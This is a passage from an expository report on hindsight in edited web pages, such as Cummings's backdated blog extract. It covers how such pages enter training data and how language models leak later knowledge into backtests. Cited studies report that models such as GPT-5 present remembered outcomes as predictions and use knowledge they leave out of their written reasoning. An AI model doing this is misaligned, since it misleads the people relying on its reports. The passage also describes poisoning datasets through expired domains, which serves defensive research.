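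Outside disasters, Wikipedia articles show less hindsight bias than people do. Oeberst, von der Beck and Cress (2020), in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, surveyed people before and after a state election, while other participants rated versions of the Wikipedia article from before and after it. The people surveyed showed hindsight bias, but the articles did not. After allowing for the raters' own hindsight bias, the researchers found substantial statistical support for the absence of bias in the articles, which is stronger evidence than a failure to detect it. The study covers only one election, but it agrees with the earlier finding that most kinds of article were free of hindsight bias.

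The reason disasters differ is less clear. Von der Beck suggests that they create an unusually strong need for an explanation, partly because people want to prevent the next disaster. The University of Münster's *Reception and production of scientific information in Wikipedia* describes a follow-up project to test three possible explanations. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2023) investigated the causes in *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*, using one field study and three experiments.

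Hindsight may well be more common on personal blogs and company history pages than on Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia studies cannot show how much more. Wikipedia's rules require a neutral point of view and verifiable sources, and strangers can challenge an edit. Bloggers and companies have no such rules to follow on their own pages, and they often benefit from seeming to have been right.

### Dominic Cummings's blog post

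Reporters established almost exactly what changed on Dominic Cummings's blog, the backdating case described earlier. The post, dated 4 March 2019, is mostly a long quotation from Lynn Klotz's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about accidents in high-security laboratories. According to The Independent's *Coronavirus*, a news agency report, the edit in April 2020 replaced the words "an example" with a little over 100 more words from Klotz. They included the article's only passage mentioning a coronavirus, which describes how two researchers in China caught SARS from samples that a laboratory had not fully inactivated and passed it on to others, one of whom died in 2004. The rest of the new text, which Full Fact reproduces, concerns anthrax, Ebola and Marburg.

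According to Online Journalism Blog, the check was simple enough to finish before the press conference ended. A search of Cummings's site for "coronavirus" led to only one post. The Conversation's *Dominic Cummings* uses archived copies to date the edit to between 11 and 15 April, and the sitemap gave the exact time as 20:55 UTC on 14 April, or 21:55 in London. Cummings returned to work at Downing Street that day after being ill, The Independent reports.

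Manavis (2020) reports in *Dominic Cummings edited an old blog to add a reference to coronaviruses* that Downing Street confirmed the edit on 26 May, the day after the press conference.

Cummings gave his explanation a year later to two parliamentary committees, and it appears in the House of Commons' *Coronavirus* (2021). "Not a single letter of what I wrote in 2019 was ever changed," he told them. He said he had expected a possible leak from a laboratory in Wuhan to become a big issue in the American presidential election, so he reread Klotz's article and pasted in a longer extract to show that others had raised the alarm a year earlier. He answered "Correct" when Greg Clark, who was chairing the session, suggested that he had added things he thought were of current interest.

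Much of this is consistent with the evidence. Klotz wrote the added words and published them in February 2019, and an accidental release of SARS in China is relevant to an argument about laboratory leaks. Cummings had also given a real warning, writing in his own comment in the post that supposedly secure laboratories "clearly present an unacceptable risk of causing a disastrous pandemic". The news agency found 15 uses of "pandemic" on the blog.

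But his defence does not cover what he said at the press conference, where he claimed to have written about "the possible threat of coronaviruses", not just to have linked to somebody else's article about laboratory accidents. The agency found no mention of coronaviruses or SARS in anything he had written before 2020. The only text on his blog that seemed to support the claim was written six weeks before the press conference but appeared under a date of March 2019.

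The evidence doesn't settle whether he meant to create that impression, because the page would look the same either way. He told the committees that he had "half-remembered and half-forgotten" Klotz's article, and Fischhoff's experiments make it plausible that someone in his position would sincerely remember a general warning about pandemics as a specific one about coronaviruses.

### Deleting the predictions that failed

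A person can also fake a prediction without editing any text. In July 2014, someone using the name FIFA Corruption on Twitter seemed to have predicted the World Cup final in detail, including a German victory in extra time and a goal by Mario Götze. They had posted many possible results before the match and deleted the wrong ones afterwards.

Selective deletion is harder to detect than an edit because everything that remains is authentic. The surviving posts did predate the match, and an archived copy from the day before would have confirmed their wording and date. Only someone who had saved the failed predictions, or noticed them at the time, could tell that the successful one was lucky. Deletion hides how many predictions the person made, which a reader needs to know to judge the one that came true.

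An analyst who clears out a blog may keep the posts that aged well because they still seem interesting and delete the rest as obsolete. This has the same effect on the analyst's apparent track record as a deliberate attempt to improve it. Clerical errors similarly changed the apparent skill of the stock analysts in the I/B/E/S database.

### Labelled retrospectives

Writers have good reason to revisit old predictions, because comparing a forecast with the outcome helps them learn from mistakes. In a labelled retrospective, the author adds a dated comment and leaves the original text visible and unchanged.

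Fischhoff's own paper is a good example, because readers can tell which ideas date from 1975. When a medical journal reprinted it in 2003, a note on the first page gave the details of the original publication, and a new commentary followed the paper under its own heading. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the paper, was published as a separate article.

Cummings could have put his longer extract at the end of the post under a line such as "Added 14 April 2020". People searching for early warnings about laboratory leaks would still have found it, as he told the committees he intended. They would also have seen that he chose to highlight SARS only after the pandemic began.

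An edit note on its own preserves less, as with the one on Michael Eric Dyson's essay. Manavis's article about the Cummings edit has a note explaining that the text now includes Downing Street's confirmation, but readers cannot see the earlier version of the opening sentence. The page also has an update date of September 2021, sixteen months after publication, with no explanation of what changed then.

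The original wording has to stay because even an honest author's later description of it is unreliable. Fischhoff found in later work that people showed hindsight bias even after he had warned them about it and told them to avoid it. An author may sincerely believe that an old post "basically predicted" a later event, and readers can judge that claim for themselves if the old text is still there.

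## How edited pages enter a training set and lose their dates

A note such as "Added 14 April 2020" helps a language model only if it survives the processing that turns web pages into training text. Developers crawl the web, extract the text of each page, filter out poor material, remove duplicates and mix the result with other sources. Capture dates often survive most of these steps, but publication dates usually survive only where they appear in the text. Several versions of one page can enter the final mixture.

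### Crawling

Many open training sets start from Common Crawl, a foundation that crawls the web roughly once a month and publishes the copied pages for free. It has collected over 100 billion pages since 2008 (Thompson, 2024, *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*). FineWeb, a well-known training set, draws 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from 96 of these crawls (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, *The FineWeb Datasets*).

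The crawler saves each page in a WARC file, which holds the server's full response and the time of capture. Any datePublished or dateModified label in the page's code is therefore still present. However, the index that researchers use to find pages leaves these labels out. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* lists the index's fields, which include the address, the language, a hash of the contents and the time of capture, which is the only date.

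The documentation's example shows how little this reveals about edits. The crawler copied Common Crawl's "Get started" page on October 14 and 16, 2025, and the two hashes differ. Somebody may have edited the page, or the two addresses, one with "www" and one without, may have returned slightly different code. A researcher would have to open both files to find out.

Some servers also send a Last-Modified header, which is supposed to give the time of the page's latest change. The original server sets this date, not the archive, according to *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014). A Last-Modified date much later than the date at the top of the article could in principle expose a stealth edit, but Thompson's figures suggest it seldom would. Only about 17% of successful responses had the header. Of 7.4 million pages with the header from two days in September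 2023, 53% gave the exact second of the crawl, and 70% gave a time within three seconds of it. Those servers had apparently built the page when the crawler requested it, so the header gave the time of that request instead of the last edit.

Common Crawl does not follow every page over time, either. Thompson reports that a crawl from 2019 and another from 2023 shared less than 0.4% of their pages. The crawler could easily miss the first version of the blogger's forecast.

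### Extracting the text

Common Crawl supplies the text of each page in a WET file. According to Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024), these files contain only the body text and none of the page's code, so the date labels are lost. Hugging Face, the company that built FineWeb, considered this text poor training material and extracted its own from the WARC files.

Developers who go back to the full page can keep the publication date, but few do. *CORTEX* (2026), which presents a newer way of organizing web text, lists FineWeb and three other widely used datasets (C4, DCLM and Nemotron-CC) as having no extracted metadata. FineWeb's records have a field called "date", but it holds the crawl date. A recipe crawled on 15 October 2021 has that date whether the cook wrote it the same week or ten years earlier.

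A date visible on the page may survive as ordinary text, depending on which parts of the page the extraction tool treats as the article. *CuraWeb* (2026), another dataset from Common Crawl, uses a tool called Resiliparse to remove advertising, headers and footers, and many sites put the date in the header or footer.

Developers who want publication dates have to recover them with software. The CORTEX team found that Resiliparse does not do this reliably and added a second tool, Trafilatura. *ContinuousBench* (2026), a test of whether synthetic text can teach models new facts, also relies on Trafilatura and collected the publication and crawl dates for 2.9 million English-language documents in Common Crawl's news collection for September 2025. The gap between the two dates shows how much time the publisher had to edit an article before it was crawled.

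Date-finding tools look for labels in a page's code and for other clues, such as a date in the address of a news article. They can miss the date or pick the wrong one. Even a perfect tool would not detect backdating, because these tools are meant to find the date a page claims. A tool that returned 4 March 2019 for Dominic Cummings's post would be correct by the usual standard, even though the post contains a backdated passage.

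### Filtering, removing duplicates and mixing

Quality filters do little to remove text with misleading dates. They typically remove spam, adult sites, pages in the wrong language and text that looks like computer code, so a well-written paragraph of hindsight passes as easily as a well-written forecast.

Removing duplicates matters much more, because it determines which versions of a page the model is trained on. The simplest method computes a hash of each document and keeps one document per hash. For CuraWeb, which covers crawls from 2013 to 2024, this reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The method removes only identical copies, so both of the blogger's forecasts would stay, since they differ by a single digit.

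Other methods look for near-duplicates by measuring how many short runs of words two documents share. These would probably catch the blogger's two versions, and the developer's rule for choosing between them would decide which forecast the model learns. ContinuousBench compares sequences of five words. If about 80% of the sequences in one article also appear in a longer one, it drops the shorter article, regardless of their dates. News stories often grow after publication, as the first report on the Newtown shooting did. When a crawler has saved both an early and a late version of such a story, this rule tends to discard the early one.

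*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) is a collection of 118 million state media articles. The version meant for searching keeps only the latest copy from each address, which reduces the total to 58 million and the English part from 79 million to 21 million. This suits people who want current text, but it also removes the evidence that an article once read differently.

The collection had so many repeats because it follows FineWeb's practice of removing duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. FineWeb's developers found that models did worse after training on text with duplicates removed across all crawls. A page that the crawler copied in ten different months can therefore appear ten times, and if the owner edited it halfway through, the training data includes both versions. Most of the repeats in that collection are probably identical because state media articles seldom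 change, but copies of a frequently edited page would vary more.

Some datasets keep some record of deduplication. A Hugging Face collection of PDF documents records how many duplicates each document had and the size of its group of near-duplicates. From a large group, a researcher can infer that other versions existed, but not how they differed or which came first.

Finally, developers mix the web text with other sources and often repeat the ones they value most. The Pile, an open dataset from 2020, includes Wikipedia three times. The model then normally trains on the text alone, so a capture date still stored in a separate field affects training only if the developer writes it into the text or uses it to select documents.

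### Finding the version that a model knows best

After this processing, it is hard to tell from a model's reported cutoff which versions of a source the model has learned. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure this without access to the training data. It defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. This date can differ between sources, such as Wikipedia and a newspaper.

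The method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicted everything with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Text that a model has seen many times in training tends to have low perplexity. Suppose an article about a football club names its manager. A model that trained mostly on copies from 2019 will find the 2019 manager's name easy to predict and a later manager's name surprising.

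Cheng and colleagues applied this idea to Wikipedia in five steps:

1. They took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited English articles and collected the version of each that was current in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They ran a model on the first 512 tokens of each version and computed the perplexity.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores and averaged the rest. This limits the influence of oddities, such as an article that was only a redirect for a month.
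4. They rescaled the monthly averages so that the model's lowest was 0 and its highest was 1, since raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models.
5. They took the month with the lowest score as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The low point is often a broad dip, so the researchers advise reading the result as a spread of dates. But larger and smaller models from the same family had their low point at the same date, and samples of 100 articles gave much the same answer as the full 5,000.

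The researchers could also check the answers, because most of the models they chose had public training data. They searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of this data for text resembling the Wikipedia articles and compared each match with all the monthly versions. If the closest version differed by less than 20% of the matched text's length, they counted the match as a copy of that month's version.

As expected, the perplexity of models trained on the Pile dropped noticeably around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first LLaMA model, best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019, nearly four years before the March 2023 date a user would have assumed. Its training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from that month, but over 80% of the Wikipedia text in the data came from versions before 2023.

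### Why the best match was so old

One cause is that new crawls contain old text. Cheng and colleagues found that a 2023 crawl includes Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. Other websites also republish Wikipedia articles, and their copies may stay the same when Wikipedia changes. FalconRW was trained only on web pages, and its developers removed Wikipedia's own site from the training data. The model still best matched Wikipedia's text from around January 2020 because it had learned from copies on other sites.

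The other cause is that duplicate removal misses many copies. The researchers found pairs of documents that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, and RedPajama's data still contained exact duplicates after its developers tried to remove them. Old versions accumulate from several crawls, while an official copy of Wikipedia usually contributes each article once, so the old text outweighs the new.

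Better duplicate removal does not fully solve the problem. Some Pythia models were trained on the Pile as published, and others on a version with duplicates removed, including the deliberate repeats of the March 2020 Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues found that the models trained on the second version lost the sharp match to that month and had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies from the web now had more influence.

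### Repeats on newer models

All the models in the 2024 study are now several generations old. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on five later models from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. The table adds two of the original models for comparison.

| Model | Training data ends | Best-matching month of Wikipedia |
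|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | 2023 | June 2019 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | May 2019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 |

The gap for the later models ranges from three to more than five years. Cheng and colleagues' set of articles ends in April 2023, so it cannot produce a match in December 2023, but the best matches are much earlier than April 2023.

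Van Adrichem and colleagues treat these gaps as errors, since they wanted to estimate when each model's training data ends. They got closer with a grammar test. They gave each model phrases such as "In 1990 there" and "In 2030 there", and took the first year for which it gave "is" or "will" a higher probability than "was". Their estimates were off by an average of 0.85 years across 13 models, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. For the smaller OLMo 2 model, the estimate was 2023, which is correct. The same model uses verbs as if the present were 2023 but best predicts Wikipedia as it stood in 2018. These results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues designed their method to find the dominant version of a source, which need not be the newest.

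Other researchers locate a model's cutoff by asking it about dated events and looking for the point where its answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (2025) did this for many models and found a drop at September 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ten months before the cutoff it attributes to OpenAI. The model's stated cutoff was September 2021, so asking a model directly is a poor way to find its cutoff.

The most recent results of this kind are closer to what developers report. Li and colleagues asked models 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month and estimated when accuracy settled at a lower level. The estimates were March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and June 2026 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the same months that Google and Anthropic give as cutoffs. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra was June 2026, although OpenAI gives 30 April. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was also June, and its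 official cutoff is 16 February, but most repetitions with resampled questions gave dates from March to June. March would fit the official cutoff, since it is the first full month afterward.

A model can, for ordinary reasons, learn information newer than its reported cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the cutoff may cover only the first stage of training. Developers may later train the model on users' preferences between answers, and this data can include newer information.

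Question tests show how recent a model's newest knowledge is, but not which version of an older page it learned best. A model could correctly answer a question about an interest rate from May 2026 and still predict the 2019 version of an encyclopedia article better than the current one. The good agreement that Li and colleagues found in 2026 models is therefore not evidence that old versions have stopped dominating. The perplexity test would be difficult to repeat on the leading commercial models because it requires the probabilities a model gives to a chosen text, which companies often withhold.

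### Why the method cannot find hindsight

Cheng and colleagues' method finds old text in supposedly new data. Retroactive edits create the opposite problem, new text under an old date, which the method is badly suited to finding.

It depends on Wikipedia's dated revision histories, which most blogs and company pages lack. If the only surviving copy of the blogger's post shows 80%, a researcher can measure how well a model predicts that copy but has no earlier version to compare it with. Low perplexity would suggest that the model had learned the text but wouldn't show when the blogger wrote it.

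Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 500 New York Times articles per month from January 2016 to July 2020. They sorted the articles by publication date but took the text from later crawls, so an article published in 2017 and revised in 2019 would count as text from 2017. This probably made little difference to the results, since most edits to news articles come within days and the study looked for changes over months and years. It would matter a great deal to someone checking whether a particular article contained hindsight.

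An early effective cutoff doesn't show that a model has learned nothing about later events either. RedPajama's training data, for example, also included the March 2023 version of Wikipedia. The method averages over thousands of articles, so a few sentences written after an election would barely change the average, but they could still be enough for the model to learn the result.

### Datasets that list addresses

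Common Crawl distributes the pages it has copied, so everybody who downloads a given crawl gets the same text. Other datasets contain only a list of web addresses with added information, such as a caption for each image. Their maintainers often cannot distribute the content because of copyright, privacy or the cost of storage. Each user has to fetch the content, possibly years after the list was made, and whatever is at the address by then goes into training.

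In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined ten image datasets of this kind. In each one, some of the addresses were on domains that had expired. A new owner could put anything at those addresses, and anyone who later downloaded the dataset would get it under the old caption. The researchers concluded that an outsider could, at little cost, have taken over enough images to influence a model. They looked for signs that anyone had done so and found none.

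Ordinary change was far more common. The researchers compared LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images published in 2021, with what its addresses showed in April 2022. About 175 million images had changed by a strict measure of similarity. The researchers sampled a few thousand domains and found that some owners had put the domain up for sale or removed content, but they found nothing that appeared malicious. The list kept its original captions, so a model trained on a later download would learn from captions and images of different ages.

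Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers publish a hash of each item when they list it. The user's software computes the hash again after downloading and discards anything that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and the researchers added the check to the most popular downloading tool.

The hash check discards a lot of data. For one dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, the researchers still had the original files. By 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, many of which may differ only in size or file format. A more tolerant hash ignores such small changes, but an attacker can design an altered image that passes it.

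Hashing would probably work no better for text pages, since trivial changes alter the hash of a whole page too. Hashing only the extracted article would avoid some of these false alarms, provided everyone used the same extraction software.

A published hash also protects a page only against edits made after the hash was computed. It can help establish when a document existed, but only with a trustworthy record of the hash's own date. If a maintainer had listed the blogger's forecast in December 2024, the hash would have matched the edited page, and the 80% figure would have passed every later user's integrity check.

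## What models learn about when things were known

A model trained on text from 2025 will probably learn that the two companies in the blogger's forecast merged in November 2024. It would learn this even if every page in its training data had the right date, because reports from November onwards give the outcome. If the data includes the edited forecast, the model may also learn, falsely, that an observer gave the merger an 80% chance in March, a mistake that accurate dates would prevent.

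Almost all experiments on this subject measure whether models know how events turned out. Many use backtests, in which a model answers questions about past events as if the date were earlier. Researchers call it temporal leakage when information from after that date reaches the model, and in finance they call the resulting error lookahead bias. There is much less evidence about models' false beliefs about when people knew something, but a rough calculation shows how large the problem could be.

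### Later events on pages with earlier dates

Take a million pages with claimed dates before some event. Suppose that their owners revised 5% of them after the event, and that 10% of the revised pages now mention it:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

So 0.5% of the pages, or 5,000, mention an event that had not happened by the date on the page. If the event was a complete surprise, all 5,000 were revised afterwards and falsely suggest that someone foresaw it.

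If people were already discussing the possibility, the false mentions would be mixed with genuine ones. Suppose 2% of the 950,000 unrevised pages raised it in advance. Those pages would account for 19,000 of the 24,000 mentions. The other 5,000, about a fifth of the total, would come from pages that somebody revised after learning the outcome. These would be hard to identify because an early mention would not be unusual.

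Both starting figures are illustrative. A 10% rate of mention is plausible for something like the pandemic, which restaurants and schools mentioned on their pages. For the merger, one revised page in 10,000 would be a high estimate, and would give five false mentions per million pages. But few people would have discussed a small merger in advance either, so a few edited forecasts could still dominate what a model learns about expectations in March. The 5% figure depends on the kind of page and the time since publication. Most edits to news articles come too soon to include later events, but other pages can keep changing for years.

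A model can learn a false date only if it sees the date together with the text. If a page loses its date during processing, the model can still learn the outcome from the page, but not a wrong date for that outcome.

### Whether a model can see through a false date

Text often contains clues to when it was written. A page dated March 2019 that mentions COVID-19 conflicts with the many pages reporting that the disease was named in February 2020. A capable model could treat the page as an exception. It might occasionally imitate such pages when writing text dated 2019, but still answer correctly when asked when the disease appeared. The blogger's 80% is harder to discount because the sentence could have been written in March.

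Models can date text surprisingly well. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) took 1,000 earnings calls from 2003 to 2022, in which company executives discuss results with investors. They removed all years and month names and asked GPT-4 to guess the year of each call. The guesses correlated with the true years at 0.79.

However, a model that can work out the true date may still follow a wrong label. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models on monthly snapshots of the US economy, using the figures agencies had published at the time. For each month, a model had to produce eight trading hypotheses, each with a predicted direction. Jia gave it the snapshot in four versions: with the real date and other clues to the period, with the real date alone, with no date, and with a date wrong by five and a half years.

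Jia then measured how much more often the models predicted falls in 11 crisis months, such as October 2008, than in 36 calm ones. Adding the real date to an undated snapshot widened this gap significantly in ten models, by 14 to 42 percentage points. For snapshots with wrong dates, Jia sorted the answers both by the date on the label and by the month the figures came from. In the same ten models, sorting by the label gave a gap 16 to 50 points larger. The models tended to predict falls from a calm month's figures if the label placed them in a crisis.

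The table compares this effect with each model's ability to name the right year for an undated snapshot from 2005 to 2024.

| Model | Named the right year | Extra gap when sorted by the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 24 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% | 45 points |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 95% | 31 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 50 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18% | 1 point (not significant) |
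| Qwen3.6-27B | 9% | 18 points |

GPT-5.5 could date every snapshot but still leaned towards the label, although less than most of the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 was nearly as good at dating them and followed the label far more. Newer models were more susceptible. All six from 2026 showed the effect, as did four of the five from 2025, but none of the 2024 models for which Jia could measure it did.

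This is evidence about prompts, not training. A user who gives a date is implicitly asking the model to accept it, and the model may just be complying with that request. There is no such request during training. The results still weaken the assumption that a model able to detect a false date will automatically ignore it. But they come mainly from one kind of task, and the effect of adding a date varied with technical settings. For Qwen3.6-27B, the effect fell from 19 points to a statistically insignificant 6 when Jia ran the model at higher numerical precision.

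Agencies publish a first estimate of a quarter's economic growth and later revise it, so several figures exist for the same quarter. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?* that models mix first estimates with later revisions when recalling such figures. The models were often right about when a particular statistic came out, but across all the statistics, a model was likely on any given day to treat at least one unpublished figure as already available. This kind of error about when something was known can arise without any false dates, because agencies announce their revisions openly. Finding the same kind of error about events would therefore not show that edited web pages had caused it.

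### Asking a model to answer from the past

Researchers who want a model's view from an earlier date often just tell it to ignore everything after that date. This is a demanding instruction. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), a study of such prompts, includes the word "TikTok" as a test item, which a model answering as of 2016 should define as the sound of a clock.

Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. When the prompt told the model to consider only information up to the call, 6.8% of the answers still mentioned "COVID-19", a term nobody could have used at the time. Without that instruction, 12.2% did, so the instruction reduced the rate by a little under half.

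Less obvious leakage is harder to count. The terms "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the model's predictions for 2020, compared with 2.2% of its predictions for 2019, which were based on calls from 2018. Adding "supply chain" to the search terms raised the figures to 26.6% and 19.7%. Some of that difference could reflect real worries in 2019, such as tariffs, so mentions of the disease by name are stronger evidence of leakage.

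In another test, the model read biographies of the two leading candidates in US House elections and predicted the winner. It was right 70% to 80% of the time even when the margin was between 0.5% and 2%, although its instructions were to use only information from before election day. Races that close should be nearly impossible to call. But the biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics that updates its pages. Unless the researchers used versions from before each vote, a biography could have revealed the winner, and the model could have been right without remembering the result.

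*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, used four tasks. Models had to predict share prices a year ahead, give the exact dates of surprising events such as disasters, list facts about a topic as of an earlier year, and name notable papers published before a certain date. For prices and events, the researchers counted only cases where the model knew the real answer, because a model can only leak what it knows. They treated a price within 3% of the real one as leaked.

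The table shows the leakage rate when the prompt only set a past date, followed by the rate when it also told the model not to use later information.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price a year ahead | 87% → 7% | 87% → 44% | 36% → 6% |
| Event one week ahead | 67% → 38% | 60% → 27% | 97% → 98% |
| Event one year ahead | 12% → 4% | 28% → 2% | 86% → 72% |
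| Facts about a topic | 13% → 10% | 20% → 21% | 14% → 14% |
| Notable papers | 82% → 86% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 77% |

The instruction worked well for some combinations of model and task, but had no effect or made results worse for others. Asking a model to check its own answer and try again often helped more. For example, it cut Gemini's leakage on events a week ahead to 20%, but no method brought the leakage rate for papers below 38%.

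Some of these figures are hard to interpret. GPT-4o improved greatly on share prices, but its answers also became less plausible, with the average gap between them and analysts' forecasts rising from $72 to $491. The questions about events were worded as if the event would happen, so the only correct response was to decline to answer. Liu and colleagues counted a fact as leaked if it was missing from the old version of the topic's Wikipedia article but present in the latest one. Editors may have later added facts that were already known when the old version was written, as they did to the Fukushima article, and a model that mentioned one of these would be wrongly counted as leaking. All three models are also old by now.

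In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested for later knowledge without relying on a telltale word. They gave a model the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation, told it the date, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. The prompt banned all knowledge from the previous three years except the figures supplied. They then repeated the request with the same figures but gave the date as 15 February 2030. A model that follows the ban should make much the same forecast both times, because it has the same figures and the same older knowledge to work from.

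The researchers did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version, on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed for all three statistics, with the largest differences around the financial crisis and the pandemic. When the models received the figures for November 2008 with the real date, their answers usually described the start of a recession and gave low forecasts. With the 2030 date, their answers focused more on the risk of inflation. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a sensible argument for a recession without mentioning any event of the period, and only the comparison with 2030 suggested that it was using more than the figures.

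A model could also fail this test because it responds to the date itself or mistakes the forecast date for the limit on its knowledge. Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts across different future dates and found that they changed somewhat, but usually too little to explain the results. In a second test, they moved the limit up to the forecast date, and all three models failed again. In explaining its forecast from August 2008, Qwen3 Instruct cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

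### Answers that hide what the model knows

A model told to answer as of a past date can word its answers accordingly and still use what it learned about later events. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of financial backtests, GPT-5 claimed prior knowledge in 39% of its answers. When the prompt declared a historical date, this fell to 1%, but accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. With that prompt, GPT-5 called 99% of its answers predictions when the questions were from the period it knew about, and 82% of those predictions were correct. Its accuracy was 39% on questions from after its knowledge ended. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed prior knowledge slightly more often when given a historical date, and its accuracy did not change.

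Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether telling a model to use only knowledge from before a given date makes it forecast as badly as it would if it didn't know the outcome. They gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The older questions had resolved before every model's reported cutoff, and the newer ones after. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two groups. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contains so much election news.

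Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not eliminate the gap, even though more than 98% of that reasoning contained no reference to anything after the limit. The gap was larger for models trained specifically for reasoning (0.097) than for the others (0.067), although their written reasoning contained slightly fewer such references.

The 48% figure is only approximate, because even a perfectly obedient model would do worse on the newer questions. It would be forecasting from January 2023, and the newer questions resolved at least two years after that, compared with at most about 16 months for the older ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that comparisons of older and newer questions can mislead even without an instruction. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, so no outcome could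 have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half. Models legitimately know more about the world close to the end of their training, and that knowledge becomes outdated.

Li, Wang and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two were about equally good on later questions. DeepSeek's additional data from that autumn may have included useful background as well as outcomes, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

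*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measures leakage in the individual claims that a model makes to support a forecast. The software splits the model's explanation into claims, checks when each one could first have been known, and estimates how much each contributes by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims. It then calculates the share of the decisive reasoning that rests on later information.

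They used 1,942 questions whose outcomes the models could have learned in training. With only an instruction to respect the date, the leaked share was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On 827 control questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs it was 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.2%, so the method raises few false alarms. (Giving the models a search tool opens a separate route for leaks.)

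When the models reviewed and corrected their own explanations, the leaked shares fell to 1.6%, 1.7% and 0.8%, but the accuracy of the forecasts hardly changed. The leaked claims may have contributed little to the forecasts, or the models may have kept using the knowledge without writing it down, as GPT-5 seems to have done. Checking only the explanations would miss this, so the low percentages are better treated as a minimum.

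A model's good record on past events may reveal little about its forecasting ability. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that once a model has seen the real figures, any answer it gives could come from either skill or memory. Forecasts of the actual future avoid this problem. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found in *ChatMacro* that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts were comparable to standard benchmarks when prompts told it to forecast as if it were in the past, but largely inaccurate and out of date when it forecast in real time.

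### Planting outcomes in the training data

The strongest evidence of how training text affects a model comes from experiments that change the text. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 95 million tokens each, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. They gave one copy documents that stated the outcomes and removed the outcomes from the other copy's documents, so that both gained the same background knowledge. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

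For questions with no documents, the two copies forecast equally well. One document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest. Background knowledge also helped, since the copy without outcomes beat the original model by 0.036 on the topics of the added documents.

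A simple model of partial memory shows why faint traces matter. Suppose that what a model remembers pulls its forecast part of the way towards the truth:

new forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

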